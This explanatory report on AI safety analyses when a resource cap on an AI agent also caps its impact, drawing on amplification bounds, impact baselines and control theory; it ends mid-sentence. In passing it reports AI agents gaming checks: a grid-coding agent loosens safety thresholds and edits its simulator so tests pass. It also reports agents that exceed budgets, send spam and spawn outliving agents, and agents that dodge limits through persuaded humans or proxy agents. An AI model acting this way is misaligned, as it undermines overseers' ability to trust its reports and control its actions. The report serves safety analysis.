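# When a cap on an AI agent's resources caps its impact: bounds on how strongly the environment amplifies inputs

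## Why limiting an agent's resources need not limit its impact

A resource cap is an enforced upper limit on what an AI agent may use, measured in a stated unit such as dollars, kilowatt-hours, hours of computation or messages sent. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own to complete a task. Its environment is everything those actions can affect, from a company's file server to the people who read its emails. The safety question is whether a cap also limits the agent's impact, the difference between what happens with the agent running and what would have happened without it.

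The argument that a cap on an agent's resources also caps its impact has the form "this agent can use at most R, so its impact is at most I". This inference needs a premise about the environment, that each unit of resources the agent puts in produces only a limited effect. The effect per unit is the environment's amplification. Without a limit on amplification, a cap on resources limits how much the agent uses but not how much impact it has.

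### The same 100 dollars in two rooms

Suppose an agent can spend at most 100 dollars in a shop. Even if it buys foolishly or maliciously, the damage stays small, because the shopkeeper won't hand over goods worth much more than the agent pays. The spending cap and the shop's prices together limit the damage.

Now suppose the same agent, with the same 100 dollars, is in the control room of a dam where, because of a wiring mistake, a light switch also opens the floodgate. Flipping the switch costs at most a cent, so the agent floods the valley and still has at least 99.99 dollars. It has stayed within its cap, and the accounting is correct. The energy that did the damage never belonged to the agent, because it was stored in water that had collected behind the dam over months.

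Opening a dam's floodgate can take few resources. Adomaitis and Fouché (2025), in *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*, reported that hackers opened a floodgate at Bremanger in western Norway and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours, or 7.2 million litres in total. The Associated Press (2026), in *Pro-Russian group claims credit for biggest-ever hack on Norway government services*, reported that they got in through a digital system that remotely controls one of the dam's valves. Nobody was hurt. A larger gate, or a village just below it, could have made the harm far worse without the intrusion requiring any more resources.

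The same is true of more ordinary cases. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. Both could run on the same computing budget, but their impact differs because only the second is connected to a system that carries out its trades.

Amplification can also change while the cap stays fixed. *Small models, big threats* (2026) tracks how openly available language models have become more capable and more efficient with computation, and how this has changed the amount of computation a single actor needs for various harmful campaigns. If the same computation does more each year, a cap on hours of computation that ruled out a campaign two years ago may not rule it out now.

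### Why people want a cap anyway

The attraction is that one can count spending, and nobody can yet read off an agent's goals.

An agent's resource use is simple to track. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes a runtime, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, that assigns each action a cost, keeps a running total and allows only actions that fit the remaining budget. The total doesn't depend on why the agent wanted the action. A budget prevents overspending but, as the paper notes, doesn't guarantee a useful result, and it doesn't guarantee a harmless one either.

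It matters that a cap is enforced from outside the agent, because it then holds even if the agent has terrible judgment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as continuously deciding how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on its own decisions. Such thrift depends on the agent's judgment, so it offers little assurance to someone who distrusts that judgment.

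An alternative to limiting an AI system's resources is to assess whether it would work against human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the chance that a powerful system would do so. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Outside reviewers may have little to go on besides the developer's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the AI developer Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR, and they called their review relatively lightweight.

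Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can decide in general whether a tool-using agent will run a dangerous program. Suppose an agent asks its computer to run a harmless program p and then, if p finishes, a dangerous program q. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous requires predicting whether p finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm solves that for all programs. If memory and running time are finite, the question can be decided, but it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. This is a worst-case result, so particular agents may still be easy to predict, but it is a reason to want a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do.

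Another argument for limits is that a safe goal is hard to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a very capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes. It shows that, under the paper's conditions, the agent's best plan is catastrophic unless the score carries a prohibitive amount of information about what its designer wants. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption only for clusters of similar outcomes, so the result is better evidence for a tendency than for a law. The paper proposes constraining the agent's capabilities, and proves that the right amount of constraint can leave the agent both safe and useful.

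Marklund and colleagues constrain optimisation by penalising the agent for moving away from a default way of behaving that uses no knowledge of the environment, so their work does not support spending caps. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns its score by reducing outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Like flipping the light switch, changing a threshold takes almost no money or computation, so a cap on either would do little to prevent it.

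*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats running out of resources as a kind of forced interruption that can change how the agent behaves beforehand. An agent near its limit may therefore act differently from the same agent with plenty left. A useful claim that a cap limits impact has to cover every behaviour the cap permits, including behaviour the cap provokes.

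### The older wish for low impact

The idea of asking for limited impact, instead of exactly the right goals, goes back at least to Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Their agent maximises its ordinary goal minus a weighted penalty, U = u − μ × (impact penalty). The penalty grows with the difference between the world with the AI switched on and the world with it left off. They recognise that tiny causes can have huge effects. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob and so decides a very close election. They argue that this should not count as high impact, since many minor effects could have swung such an election, and they look for measures that count only what one could predict beforehand. But if the agent can foresee the voter's reaction, it can decide the election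 by choosing what to serve, which takes so few resources that a cap may not prevent it. They also worry that lowering μ step by step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe range in between.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) splits the problem into choosing a default world for comparison, choosing a measure of difference and having a model that predicts the effects of actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during operation, which yields formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Such penalties change what the agent prefers to do, and in Armstrong and Levinstein's version the agent calculates the penalty itself from its own probability estimates. A resource cap removes options without changing the agent's preferences, so it doesn't need the agent's cooperation,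 but it limits impact only if there is a bound on how strongly the environment amplifies the agent's inputs.

### Where the limit on amplification has to come from

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general architecture for proving such claims, with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. From it one can work out what would follow from a given output.
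- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest kind is a formal proof. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure also qualifies.

The cap on the agent's resources sets R, and the specification sets I, the largest acceptable impact. The verifier then has to show that no behaviour that uses at most R leads to an impact above I. Neither number contains any information about how using resources affects the world, so that information has to come from the world model.

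The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model," so it depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the model of the control room wrongly shows the light switch wired only to the lamp, a verifier can correctly prove from that model that 100 dollars cannot flood the valley, and the valley can still flood.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. An over-approximating model allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. For people, whom nobody can model precisely, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check every one. This protects against the missing wire, but a model cautious enough to let any switch be connected to anything allows any impact with any amount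 of resources, so the verifier can't prove a limit on impact. People disagree about whether anyone can build a world model between these extremes for an environment that nobody fully controls.

One of their worked examples, an AI system that manages a data centre, shows that verifying a cap on resources need not verify a cap on impact. The specification includes compliance with legal caps on computation, and the world model consists of the shared computers, the isolation between tenants and the secured hardware. A proof in that setting could establish that a tenant never exceeds its allotted computation, but nothing about what the tenant's program does to the rest of the world, because the model doesn't include the rest of the world.

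### Sensitivity, Lipschitz constant and gain

A system's sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes a little. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on sensitivity that holds everywhere, so changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount. A looser limit has the form "impact is at most γR + β", where R is the amount of resources the agent uses. The gain γ allows for the impact that each further unit of resources can add, and the offset β allows for what the environment can release however small the input.

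Some invented figures make the difference visible. Measure impact as the dollar value of the change to other people's property. In the shop, let the worst possible purchase do 2 dollars' worth of damage for each dollar spent. In the control room, let the agent shop online on the same terms, but let it also flip the switch for one cent and cause a flood that does 5 million dollars of damage. The worst the agent can do is then:

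| Cap | Worst impact in the shop | Worst impact in the control room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half a cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 1 cent | 2 cents | $5,000,000 |
| 1 dollar | $2 | $5,000,001.98 |
| 100 dollars | $200 | $5,000,199.98 |

The shop has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Halving the cap also halves the worst case, which is what people hope a cap will do.

The control room has no Lipschitz constant. Increasing spending from half a cent to one cent adds about $5 million of damage, a rate of $1 billion per extra dollar spent. Starting from nine tenths of a cent, the rate is $5 billion per dollar. The rate grows without limit as the starting point approaches the price of the switch, so no number L is large enough to bound it.

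A bound with an offset does exist, with γ = 2 and β = 5,000,000, but it is nearly useless because cutting the cap from $100 to $1 only lowers the guaranteed maximum from $5,000,200 to $5,000,002. Keeping the valley dry would require a cap below one cent, which is too little for an agent to do much work.

An experiment that tests only a narrow range of caps can miss strong amplification elsewhere. In the table, raising the cap from 50 dollars to 51 increases the worst case by 2 dollars in both the shop and the control room. A tester who looked only at that range would wrongly conclude that the two environments amplify resources equally.

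### What a claim of this kind requires

A person who wants to make the claim "at most R, so at most I", or to check someone else's, has to do the following:

1. Name the resource and its unit, and confirm that every way the agent can act on the environment draws on the cap. One free action with a large effect is enough to sink the claim.
2. Define impact: the baseline for comparison and the measure of difference.
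3. Write down the amplification bound, an upper limit on the impact of any behaviour that costs at most R. It must include the offset.
4. Fix the horizon, the length of time over which impact counts, and check that the bound survives feedback. An agent that earns money and spends it again may put far more than R into the environment.
5. Justify the bound, either by proof from a written world model or by an estimate from data with an honest margin of error.
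6. Search the real environment, its machines and its people, for light switches that the model leaves out.
7. Choose R so that the bound stays below I. With a gain and an offset this means R ≤ (I − β)/γ. If β is already larger than I, this bound cannot justify any cap, however small.
8. Keep checking the assumptions while the agent runs, because an electrician can rewire the switch after someone has signed the certificate.

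## Choosing what to meter and what to count as impact

Amplification is impact divided by resources used, so an amplification figure is meaningless without units for both. An upper bound of 2 could mean 2 dollars of damage per dollar spent, or 2 deaths per email sent. Whoever makes the safety claim usually chooses the units too, and a careless or self-serving choice can make a dangerous environment look safe.

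### Which resource to count

Developers already budget agents in several units at once. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives example limits for a single agent: 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside software, 10 rounds of work and 5 dollars of external costs. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their own abilities into cheap programs. Each agent gets one graphics processor, a budget for model use and a time budget in minutes, and the run stops when either budget runs out. The agent also has internet access, but the task sets no separate budget for it.

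Money is the broadest resource to meter, since it counts anything with a price, including web searches, rented servers and couriers, in a single unit. It leaves out whatever is free. Enforcement can also lag behind spending. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared several ways of capping an agent's bill and found that common tools check the total only after each call returns, so one call can exceed the cap before the tool blocks the next.

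Computation, counted in tokens or processor hours, is easy to measure on machines the developer controls. Capping it limits how much an agent can plan, but hardly limits what the agent can do once it has a plan, because the command that deletes a database is only a few tokens long. Khan points out that some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual output limit doesn't cover.

Tool calls track impact more closely, since a software agent affects the outside world through its tools. But one call may read a file and another may empty a bank account. Counting calls is also a poor way to limit spending. In Khan's tests, limits on the number of steps let spending reach as much as 13.95 times a cap of about half a cent. Counting messages makes sense for an agent that works mainly by persuading people, but the meter should count each recipient. Otherwise, a note to one colleague counts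 the same as a note to a list of 50,000.

Time is useful to meter because every channel uses it and no agent can get more of it. All eight agent frameworks in Ye and Tan's survey offer time-outs. But a time limit caps impact only if we know how fast each channel can work. What an agent starts may also continue after the agent stops. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, for example, describes agents that create child agents which outlive them.

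Energy is a good unit to meter for a robot arm because energy is conserved, so the energy supplied to the arm limits how hard it can hit. It is a weak unit for a software agent because a low-energy signal can have a large effect. For example, the signal that opens a floodgate can carry less energy than a lamp uses in a second.

Whatever the unit, telling the agent its budget is not enough to keep it within that budget. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models used fewer tools as the price per call rose, but they still systematically exceeded the budget.

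### One free channel makes the amplification infinite

Suppose an agent pays for everything it buys but can send email for free, and each email wastes 2 dollars' worth of the recipient's time. If the agent sends 1,000 emails and buys nothing, it causes 2,000 dollars of damage while spending zero. Its amplification is 2,000 divided by zero, so no gain γ, however large, makes "impact is at most γR" true when R is zero. A bound with an offset β holds only if β covers all the impact the free emails can have, and lowering the cap does not lower β.

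*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email whose sender claimed to be an AI agent with a rented server, a wallet holding $4.75, a metered model budget and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. The wallet did not limit whom the agent could write to. The model budget was a partial limit, since writing a letter takes tokens, but an agent with full control of a server can write a short script that sends the same letter to thousands of people.

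In December 2025 the agents in AI Village, a public experiment, received the goal of doing random acts of kindness. According to a machine-written summary from AI Digest, which runs the experiment, one agent had sent eleven thank-you emails to software developers by the end of the first day and another had sent twenty-four. The emails were unsolicited, and the software developer Simon Willison called them spam. Each email did little harm, but the harm fell on people outside the experiment, and no budget counted their time.

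Unmetered channels can be easy to overlook. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) counts a successful tool call as one unit and a failed one as zero. That is reasonable for a question-answering agent that searches for facts, but it would be risky for an agent that makes payments, because a payment request can time out, count as a failure and still go through.

The operator can close a free channel, count its use against the agent's budget, or bound it through some other limit. If the email server accepts at most 10 messages a second and the agent runs for 24 hours, it can send at most 864,000 emails and waste at most 1,728,000 dollars' worth of time. That figure becomes the offset, which is finite but probably far above any impact the operator would accept.

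### Resources that belong to someone else

An agent can also draw on resources it doesn't own. It can use a free trial, run up a bill on its operator's credit, or talk an employee into doing the work. On some financial networks, a program can borrow and repay a large sum within one transaction. A meter on the agent's own funds records none of this. Naiff and Goel similarly point out that an agent with a limit on its own power may get around the limit by persuading a human to act for it.

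Suppose an agent spends 1 dollar on a message to a marketing manager, who believes it and spends 10,000 dollars of company money on a campaign that does 20,000 dollars of damage. The amplification is 20,000 if only the agent's dollar counts as input, and about 2 if the company's money counts too. Either count is sound if the cap applies to the same money. It is a mistake to calculate an amplification of 2 by counting everybody's money and then cap only the agent's own spending. A 1 dollar cap would then appear to limit the damage to 2 dollars, when 20,000 is possible. The manager's labour must also either count as an input, at some hourly price, and be covered by the cap, or count as part of the environment, which makes the amplification larger.

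Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its helper agents add up to no more than its own. This rule is simple but easy to get wrong in code. When Khan ran several helpers that drew on one budget at the same time without coordinating, they overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions with proper bookkeeping never did.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for each action that changes something outside the agent and that the agent can't freely undo. The charge depends on total exposure within an accounting boundary, such as one company over one month, so splitting a large action into many small ones doesn't reduce the total charge. The proof covers only what happens within the boundary, so an agent that opens new sessions or works through a proxy can escape the charge unless the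 rules add together everything under common control.

### The baseline

Impact is a distance from what would have happened otherwise, and there is more than one "otherwise". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several baselines on simple simulated agents that lose reward for having an impact:

- Comparing the world with its starting state counts every change against the agent, including changes it had nothing to do with. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
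- Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted avoids that. But an agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt then put the vase back, because in the baseline world the vase broke.
- Comparing each step with doing nothing for that one step removes both incentives. On its own it misses delayed damage. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline.

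A capped agent need not be rewarded for low impact, so these temptations matter less here than the miscounting behind them. If the baseline is the starting state, a river that rises by itself counts as the agent's impact even when the agent spends nothing, which inflates the offset. The step-by-step baseline makes it hard to add up the impact of a long plan. The world without the agent is usually the best baseline for a cap. Armstrong and Levinstein define it precisely by imagining that the AI's start signal crosses an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. "The AI never started" is then an event with a probability, and one can compare the futures that follow from it with those that follow from the AI running.

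That baseline can miss impact when there are several agents. The online article *low impact* describes two AI systems that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Without one, the other would do nearly everything the first would have done, so each has almost no impact of its own, even though the pair can have an enormous one. Removing both from the baseline fixes this.

Some proposals use a more active baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a baseline agent that always leaves the decision to a human, so damage the human would have done anyway doesn't count. Chen compares each action with a safer version of it, such as "send email" with "save draft", or "execute trade" with a trade on paper only. The contract fixes these pairs in advance so that the operator can't see the charge first and then choose the comparison that makes it smallest.

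### The variables and the distance

Two worlds always differ somewhere, if only in the position of some atoms, so a measure of impact has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein do this by coarse-graining. They pick a very large number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat two worlds as the same if all these quantities agree. Each group of matching worlds is a cell. The impact is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

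D = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here X means that the AI is switched on, ¬X means that it is not, and V_w is the list of the chosen quantities' values in world w. The original notation for this number is R, but this report uses D to avoid confusion with the resource cap. The hope is that, with so many quantities, an AI can't do anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

Read literally, the formula can miss a catastrophe. Suppose it tracks 100 quantities that behave like fair coin tosses, plus whether a valley is flooded. Without the AI the valley is certain to stay dry, and with the AI it is certain to flood. In either case, the coin tosses spread the probability evenly over 2^100 cells. The largest difference for any one cell is therefore about 10^−30, and each further coin toss halves it. Adding variables should make the measure stricter, but here it makes the flood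 harder to detect. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula, and taking the maximum over groups of cells, such as all those in which the valley floods, fixes the problem. Statisticians call this maximum the total variation distance, and in this example it equals 1.

Even the repaired formula never exceeds 1, so a flood that is certain to happen gets the same score whether it fills one cellar or covers a country. Krakovna and colleagues found a related fault in a measure based on whether the agent can restore the baseline, which gives the same score to one broken vase as to a hundred. Their replacement averages, over all possible states of the world, how much harder the agent has made each one to reach. The later method behind *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Both methods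 depend on what the agent itself can do, and Naiff and Goel warn that an agent can hide a gain in power from such a measure by creating a second agent to hold it. For a cap, a plain quantity like expected dollars of damage or expected deaths is often easier to defend.

The choice of variables matters at least as much as the formula. Naiff and Goel retell the case of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by mass displaced, killing every human counts as trivial by comparison. Current tests of office agents avoid this problem by tracking a few things exactly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an agent's changes to simulated office data with the changes the user authorised. Across 201 tasks and 11 leading models, 15.2% of runs made unauthorised changes, as did 12.8% of the runs that reached their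 goal. This comparison measures damage to records well but doesn't cover effects on people who read the agent's emails.

### Realised or foreseeable impact

Armstrong and Levinstein's story of the breakfast that swings an election shows why we must choose between two meanings of impact. Realised impact is any difference an action makes, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Foreseeable impact is the difference an action makes to probabilities, as judged beforehand.

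Foreseeable impact can distinguish an AI that changes an election's winner by accident from one that does so deliberately, even when realised impact is the same. Suppose everyone else's votes tie, apricots always lead the voter to choose Alice, biscuits always lead to a vote for Bob, and without the AI the voter would choose a breakfast by tossing a coin. An AI that serves breakfast at random changes the winner half the time, so its realised impact is often huge. But Alice's chance of winning is 50% with or without the AI, so the foreseeable impact is zero. Now suppose the AI knows about the voter's habits, wants Alice to win and serves apricots. It also changes the winner half the time, but it raises Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so the foreseeable impact is 0.5.

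It also handles chaotic processes, in which a tiny disturbance grows into a large one. If the flap of a wing can move a hurricane, so can anything the agent does, and a worst-case bound on realised impact is useless at any budget. *low impact* adds that an agent whose every action already counts as maximal has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose. Armstrong's earlier blog post *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed* recommends estimating the probability of an outcome with the AI, then without it, and only then subtracting. An AI may be sure that it will shift some hurricane without knowing where to, so estimating the difference directly gives a large number, even though the two probabilities are nearly equal for each particular place.

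Foreseeable impact leaves out harm to people nobody could name in advance. *low impact* gives the example of releasing a poison without knowing who will get hurt. If it kills 100 people in a city of a million, each resident's risk rises by only 1 in 10,000, and a measure that tracks residents one by one will barely register it. Tracking total deaths fixes this case, but harm that the forecaster doesn't understand is harder to capture. An agent that doesn't know that a light switch also opens a floodgate would foresee no impact from flipping it. The probabilities should therefore come from the world model used to prove the guarantee, not from the agent's beliefs.

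We still have to decide how far a guarantee may rely on the agent's ignorance. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the behaviour "serve apricots", which elects Alice whether or not the agent knows why. Excluding it requires a proof that the agent can't find out which breakfast gets Alice elected.

Chaos can sometimes supply such a proof. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that chaos theory can show that certain predictions are impossible for any intelligence, however capable, given a small uncertainty about the starting conditions. How much this limits an agent depends on the size of that uncertainty. Suppose a disaster happens if 1,000 hidden coins plus one coin placed by the agent show an even number of heads. If the agent can't see the hidden coins, the chance of disaster is 50% whatever it does. If it can read each coin with 99% accuracy, its best choice raises that chance by less than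 one in a billion, because the errors accumulate. With 99.99% accuracy, it can raise the chance to about 91%. So a guarantee that relies on the agent's poor foresight needs a proven limit on what the agent can measure, look up or buy from someone who knows. It also needs a limit on how often the agent can act, since repeated small corrections can steer some chaotic systems.

### One environment with two amplifications

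Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent can act only by sending emails through a service that charges 1 dollar per 1,000. The meter is complete and the baseline is the world without the agent. Handling 1,000 emails costs the companies that carry them 2 dollars. Reading one email takes 4 minutes, which is worth 2 dollars at 30 dollars an hour, so 1,000 emails take up 2,000 dollars' worth of their readers' time.

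The amplification is 2 if impact means the carriers' costs and 2,000 if it means the readers' time. If the largest acceptable impact is 1,000 dollars, the first measure justifies a cap of 500 dollars and the second a cap of 50 cents. An agent with the 500-dollar cap can send half a million emails and waste a million dollars' worth of people's time, even though its impact is correctly certified as at most 1,000 dollars under the first measure.

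A judge can catch a bad impact measure by scoring a few known disasters before looking at the agent. The measure is wrong if it gives a flood or a mass spam campaign a low score, or if the score stays the same when the disaster becomes ten times larger. The judge can also ask who could lose something without changing the score. Averages hide losses, since 2,000 dollars spread over a million customers is a fifth of a cent each. Totals that set gains against losses hide them too. An agent that takes a million dollars from one person and gives it to another leaves total wealth unchanged, and an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as the cure saves leaves the death rate unchanged. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars also turns 2,000 into 2, but this doesn't mislead anyone as long as the units are stated.

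Readers may also want to check how much the figure changes under a rival measure and when the claimant chose the original one, because someone who has already seen the results can pick a flattering measure. If the figure rises from 2 to 2,000, the claimant needs to explain why the losses left out of the original measure don't matter. There may be an honest reason, for instance that a mail carrier only wants to know about its own costs. The claim should then read "at most 1,000 dollars of handling costs", and nobody should shorten it to "low impact".

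## Writing the amplification bound and deriving the guarantee

Once someone has chosen the meter, the baseline and the measure of impact, everything about the environment that matters for a cap fits into one function. Let a behaviour be a complete rule for acting, which covers what the agent does in every situation it might meet, and let its cost be the most it can ever spend. The worst-case response to a cap R is then

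ω(R) = sup { impact of b : b is a permitted behaviour that costs at most R }

Here sup stands for supremum, the smallest number that no impact in the set exceeds. It differs from a maximum only when the agent can get as close as it likes to some figure without reaching it. For example, if the agent can do any amount of damage below 200 dollars but not 200 itself, the set has no largest member and its supremum is 200.

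The worst purchase in the shop does 2 dollars of damage per dollar spent, so ω(R) = 2R. A higher cap permits everything a lower cap permits, so ω never falls as R rises. ω(0) is the impact of actions that use none of the capped resource, such as unmetered emails.

The guarantee now takes two lines to derive. Every behaviour that costs at most R has an impact of at most I exactly when ω(R) ≤ I:

- If ω(R) ≤ I, then any behaviour within the cap has an impact of at most ω(R), and therefore at most I.
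- If every behaviour within the cap has an impact of at most I, then I is an upper bound on the set of impacts. Since ω(R) is the smallest upper bound, ω(R) ≤ I.

Capping resources at R guarantees an impact of at most I if and only if ω(R) ≤ I, so a bound on the environment is a precondition for the guarantee. Anyone who claims the guarantee also claims this bound, whether or not they thought about the environment. The proof makes no assumption about the agent's goals or intelligence. The guarantee depends only on the value of ω at the chosen cap, not on how steeply ω climbs before it.

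Nobody can list every behaviour in a realistic environment, and even a thousand harmless runs don't prove an upper limit on ω. In practice, one therefore proves an amplification bound, a function B with ω(R) ≤ B(R), and checks that B(R) ≤ I. This check can fail even in a safe environment, because B(R) may be far above ω(R). To show that a cap is too high, one has to find a behaviour within the cap whose impact exceeds I. For example, flipping the dam's light switch once proves that ω(1 cent) is at least 5 million dollars.

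Control engineers reason the same way when they define the gain of a system as the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs. Lecture notes from the Stockholm technical university KTH (2010) give the example of a device whose output never exceeds K times its input and equals K times its input at one input value. An input that holds that value for one unit of time and is otherwise zero achieves the ratio K, so the gain is K even if the device is far less sensitive at all other values.

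### A Lipschitz bound is sufficient but not necessary

A Lipschitz constant L gives the simplest amplification bound. The agent's input differs from the baseline's zero input by at most R, so the outcomes differ by at most LR, which gives ω(R) ≤ LR. In the shop, L is 2, so a cap of 25 dollars limits the impact to 50.

A cap can work even if the environment is not Lipschitz, because the derivation compares each behaviour only with doing nothing, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the difference between any two behaviours. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* distinguishes these requirements. A system has finite gain if its output is at most a constant times its input, and finite incremental gain if it is globally Lipschitz, which is a stricter requirement.

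Suppose a shop sells goods that can do 1 dollar of damage per dollar spent, plus one chainsaw that costs 50 dollars and can do 100 dollars of damage. At a cap of 49.99 dollars, the worst case is 49.99 dollars of damage, and one more cent raises it to 100. Because of this jump, the worst-case damage ω(R) is not a Lipschitz function of the cap R. But ω(R) ≤ 2R holds at every cap, so a cap of 25 dollars limits the damage to at most 50.

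The guarantee does not even need a bound of the form LR. Sontag calls finite gain "far too strong a requirement" for nonlinear systems in general, and replaces the straight line with a curve. One reason is that the shape of a bound depends on how impact is measured. Suppose an agent with R litres of weedkiller can ruin a square patch of lawn of up to 4R square metres. If impact means area, the bound is a straight line with L = 4. If impact means the length of the patch's side, the bound is 2√R metres, which has no Lipschitz constant, even though the lawn is equally safe. The guiding principle in Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* is that notions of stability should survive such nonlinear changes of variables.

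### A gain with an offset

Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, calls β in the bound γR + β the bias term. Schuster includes it to cover systems whose output is not zero when their input is zero. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) calls a similar term the residual constant.

In a physical system, the offset often comes from energy already stored at the start, so β depends on the starting state. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) writes β as a function of the initial condition. A dam has a large offset when the lake is full and a small one when the lake is nearly empty, even if the wiring is the same.

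An environment has many valid pairs of γ and β, and a lower gain may come with a higher offset. In the chainsaw shop, both 2R and R + 50 are valid bounds:

| Cap | True worst case | Bound 2R | Bound R + 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 dollars | $10 | $20 | $60 |
| 50 dollars | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 500 dollars | $550 | $1,000 | $550 |

Both bounds hold, so we can use whichever is lower at a given cap. *Free Parametrization* defines the gain as the smallest γ for which the bound holds with some offset, however large. By an analogous definition, this shop's gain is 1, and someone who saw the gain but not the offset would expect a cap of 50 dollars to limit the damage to 50 dollars.

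### Power laws and ceilings

Some environments respond strongly to the first bit of input and more weakly to the rest. A power law, ω(R) ≤ cR^α with α between 0 and 1, describes this pattern. With c = 100, α = 1/2 and R in dollars, the bound is 100√R. A cap of 1 cent then limits damage to $10, a cap of $1 limits it to $100, and a cap of $100 limits it to $1,000.

The slope of this curve is 50/√R. It is 500 at 1 cent and 5,000 at a hundredth of a cent, and it grows without limit as R approaches zero, so the curve has no Lipschitz constant. Damage per dollar also grows without limit, so no finite gain bounds the damage without an offset. A cap of R ≤ (I/c)^(1/α), which here means R ≤ (I/100)², still keeps the damage to at most I. Halving the acceptable damage requires reducing the cap to a quarter of its size.

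Abrupt switching is one source of such behaviour. In *Results on input-to-state stability for hybrid systems*, Cai and Teel show by example that a system that mixes smooth motion with sudden jumps can recover exponentially fast from small disturbances but have no linear gain, even for small inputs.

A power law with α below 1 assumes diminishing returns, and that assumption is easy to break. Suppose an agent can do 10 dollars of damage with 1 cent, and can do the same to each of 100 different victims. It then does 1,000 dollars of damage with 1 dollar, when the square-root bound allows only 100. The bound can hold only if the agent's actions interfere with one another, as they roughly do when one trader keeps buying the same share. Similarly, if 100 agents each have a separate cap of 1 cent and their effects add up, the total damage can reach 1,000 dollars, so the operator has to bound their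 combined spending and combined impact.

A ceiling, ω(R) ≤ S, holds when only a limited amount of value is within the agent's reach. An agent confined to a disk whose contents are worth 500 dollars can destroy at most 500 dollars' worth of data, whatever its budget. If S is no larger than I, the guarantee holds without any cap on resources. Otherwise the ceiling has to be combined with another bound. For example, if the agent also does at most 2 dollars of damage per dollar spent, the total damage is at most the smaller of 2R and 500 dollars.

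Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, cover several of these shapes with one definition. Their gain function can be any continuous function that starts at zero and never decreases, so it may follow a power law or level off at a ceiling. A constant factor is a very special case. Adding an offset also allows for jumps at zero. *Characterization of input-to-output stability for infinite-dimensional systems* (2024) states a related result, that the map from a system's state and input to its output is bounded on every bounded set exactly when it is bounded by a constant plus an increasing function of the state and an increasing function of the input. Likewise, if ω(R) is finite at every cap, some continuous increasing curve always lies above it, although the curve may be too high to be useful.

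### Input-to-state stability

The bounds so far treat the agent's input as a single quantity. But real environments change while the agent acts, and they may already be disturbed when it starts. The standard tool for handling this is input-to-state stability, which *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) traces to work Sontag published in 1989.

Let |x(t)| be the environment's distance from its resting state at time t, and let u(t) be the rate at which the agent puts in resources. The environment is input-to-state stable if, for every starting state and every input,

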